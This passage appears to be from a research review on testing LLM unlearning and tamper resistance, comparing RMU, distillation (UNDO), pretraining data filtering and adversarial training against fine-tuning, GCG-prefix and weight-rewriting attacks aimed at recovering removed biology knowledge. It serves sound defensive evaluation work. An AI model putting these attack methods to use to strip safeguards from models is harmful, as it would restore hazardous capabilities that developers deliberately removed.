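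Feng and colleagues also object to the adapted GCG attack that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU, because the text it adds could in principle contain the answers. The attack adds 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which can carry at most 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits, so correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would fit in 1,430 bits. But Łucki and colleagues optimized the text on fewer than ten questions, too few to supply hundreds of answers.

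A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology quiz until it overfitted, then used that model and seven of the questions to find a single prefix to put before every question. With this prefix, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have leaked information about the answers, or it may only have helped the model with multiple-choice questions. Either way, nobody had removed any knowledge from the original model, so a 14-point rise is not enough to show that unlearning failed. The verdict on RMU still holds because it is based on fine-tuning with ten unrelated examples, not on GCG.

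### Comparing the attack with a model that never had the knowledge

Retraining can teach a model new material as well as revive the old, but a model trained in the same way without the forget set has nothing to revive. Let A_U(n) be the unlearned model's accuracy after n attack steps and A_R(n) the accuracy of this never-trained reference model. The difference

A_U(n) − A_R(n)

measures how much the attacker gains from knowledge that unlearning left behind. If it is zero throughout the attack, the unlearning has done as well as never teaching the material, even if both models eventually answer every question. The reference model thus provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing when researchers count steps to recovery.

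*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls comparison with a retrained model the gold standard, but says retraining is computationally infeasible for modern language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made retraining feasible by using models with only 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's outputs until the two were almost identical on both languages.

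The imitator appeared to have lost its Korean on any test of outputs. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the reference did. They tried several learning rates and judged each model by the most successful attack. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The evaluator therefore has to attack the reference model too, because the imitator would have passed a test that only compared outputs before the attack.

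This result suggested a defense. Lee and colleagues first unlearned the unwanted ability by ordinary methods, then distilled the unlearned model, training a fresh one to imitate it. The fresh model learns from the outputs and never receives the old weights, where the hidden ability remains. In some of their tests, its attack curve came close to the reference model's, but the result depended on the unlearning method. When they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, distillation after RMU worked less well, probably because RMU had separated the two pairs of operations poorly.

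A variant called UNDO uses less compute because it starts from the unlearned model, damaged with noise, instead of from random weights. At its strongest setting, it matched the reference model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. After 500 attack steps, it held up better than RepNoise and other methods.

The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. On the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but lowered its general-knowledge score by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much text as the original training data. In this test, they also compared UNDO with other unlearning methods, not with a Gemma that had never seen the material, so the results don't show how much hidden knowledge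 remained.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8% of the documents in the main training data.

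O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers in the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four attack runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. They report that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. They compared filtering with Circuit Breakers, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Circuit Breakers had done well in Che and colleagues' tests. They didn't test RMU, and they left out TAR partly because re-tests had found it weak and damaging to the model.

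O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text. Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Łucki and colleagues had broken RMU in much the same way, by training on unrelated text. This kind of test therefore distinguishes the two defenses that hide knowledge from filtering, which keeps a model from learning it.

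The longer attack is also evidence about whether Che and colleagues' attacks recovered old biology knowledge or taught it from scratch. The filtered models resisted far more training on biology papers, so 16 steps probably weren't enough to teach much of it, although the models differ.

These results come from the designers of the defense, and the models had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology quiz. They removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered model scored 34.7%, so an attack had only 8.5 points to recover. In a version of the quiz without answer choices, the filtered models scored at about chance.

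One attack on the models' internal activations worked on multiple-choice questions but not when the choices were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format. If so, an evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that the defense had failed.

Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. Filtering may also be useless against behavior that requires no precise knowledge. In their tests on smaller models, filtering toxic text out of the training data barely improved resistance to fine-tuning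 and made the models easier to jailbreak with examples in the prompt.

### Outside tests of filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested two of the released models. They argue that the speed of an attack depends partly on how a model's weights represent knowledge, not just on what knowledge they contain. An attacker can rewrite the weights to make fine-tuning faster or slower without changing any output. The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on WMDP questions, for 293 steps each time, and tested it on 100 others.

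| Model | Accuracy with the original weights | Accuracy after rewriting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 45.3% | 54.0% (rewritten to learn faster) |
| Unfiltered | 60.0% | 42.7% (rewritten to learn slower) |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. No attacker would slow down the unfiltered model, so the relevant comparison is 54.0% with 60.0%. That puts filtering's advantage at 6.0 points, down from 14.7, and with 100 questions the sampling error on each score is about 5 points. They also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have widened the gap again.

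The training may also have taught the filtered model to exploit the quiz, since its original score of 45.3% is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is far below the original 10,000 steps. But their test shows that resistance to one attack can depend on how the weights happen to be written, so evaluators should try such rewrites before crediting the training data for the resistance.

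Filtering looks much weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on web text without its most medical documents, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. They counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one did. At the largest size, this took only about 100,000 tokens, and applying RMU after filtering raised the number to 150,000. Their own method, which also trains the model at intervals throughout training to predict medical text badly, raised it to 2.09 million.

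These figures are compatible with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts a quiz would test. These figures also come from much smaller models. But they are a reason not to treat a token count from one experiment as a general property of filtering.

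*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models of proteins instead of language. Removing viral data lowered the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements on viral proteins by 0.116. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that included viral data, the filtered model was still 0.063 behind the unfiltered one. The gap disappeared when the researchers first trained the filtered model on the withheld data. Filtering is therefore most useful when the attacker can't easily obtain the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

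### Adversarial training and its stated limit

Adversarial training of image classifiers has a longer record. At each stage of training, it searches for the most damaging change to each image within the limit ε, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimize

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label and δ the change. The claim covers only changes up to ε.

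Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in almost every case, but more than 10 points lower for only 13 classifiers. Two years after the standard version of adversarial training appeared, they described the approach as one of the few that nobody had defeated. The protection was only partial, since even Carmon and colleagues' well-regarded variant mislabeled about two in five images under the strongest attacks.

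AutoAttack is useful partly because it doesn't reduce every classifier's accuracy to zero. Croce and Hein also found a problem much like the one with rewritten weights. Dividing a classifier's output scores by a constant doesn't change the labels it assigns. One defended classifier had a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which made the standard attack ineffective. After they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

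### What these defenses have in common

The claims for all three defenses are fairly narrow. Adversarial training is meant to resist image changes only up to a set size, filtering to withhold only knowledge that the attacker doesn't supply, and distillation to slow relearning. Each also has a mechanism that would explain why it works. A filtered model wasn't trained on most of the material, a distilled model doesn't reuse the old weights, and an adversarially trained classifier was trained on attacks designed for its weights at the time.

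TAR shows that these features are not enough. Its designers stated how many steps it had survived and also simulated attacks during training, but small changes to the fine-tuning broke it. One difference may be that image attackers search a small, well-defined region around each picture, while fine-tuning can change a model in many more ways. A plausible mechanism makes a defense worth testing further but can't replace the testing.

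The reference model fits the pattern less well, because only some of these defenses have one. Distillation can be compared with a model never trained on the target knowledge, and a model trained on filtered data is close to being such a model. Adversarial training and Constitutional Classifiers have no equivalent, and the classifiers made attacks harder without removing any knowledge. A reference model seems to make results easier to interpret rather than make the defense stronger.

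These three defenses were chosen because they lasted, and three cases are too few to establish a rule. If half of all published defenses had some feature, three picked at random would all have it one time in eight. The cases aren't equally well established either, since only adversarial training has faced years of determined outside attack.

Models trained on filtered data are still useful as controls. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, so an evaluator can apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model, attack it, and run the same attack on the filtered one. This avoids training a reference model from scratch, which took them about five days on 128 processors. The filtered model is an imperfect reference because the filter removed some harmless biology text and probably missed some dangerous text. But if the attack appears to recover as much knowledge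 from the filtered model as from the unlearned one, the evaluator should suspect the protocol before the unlearning method.
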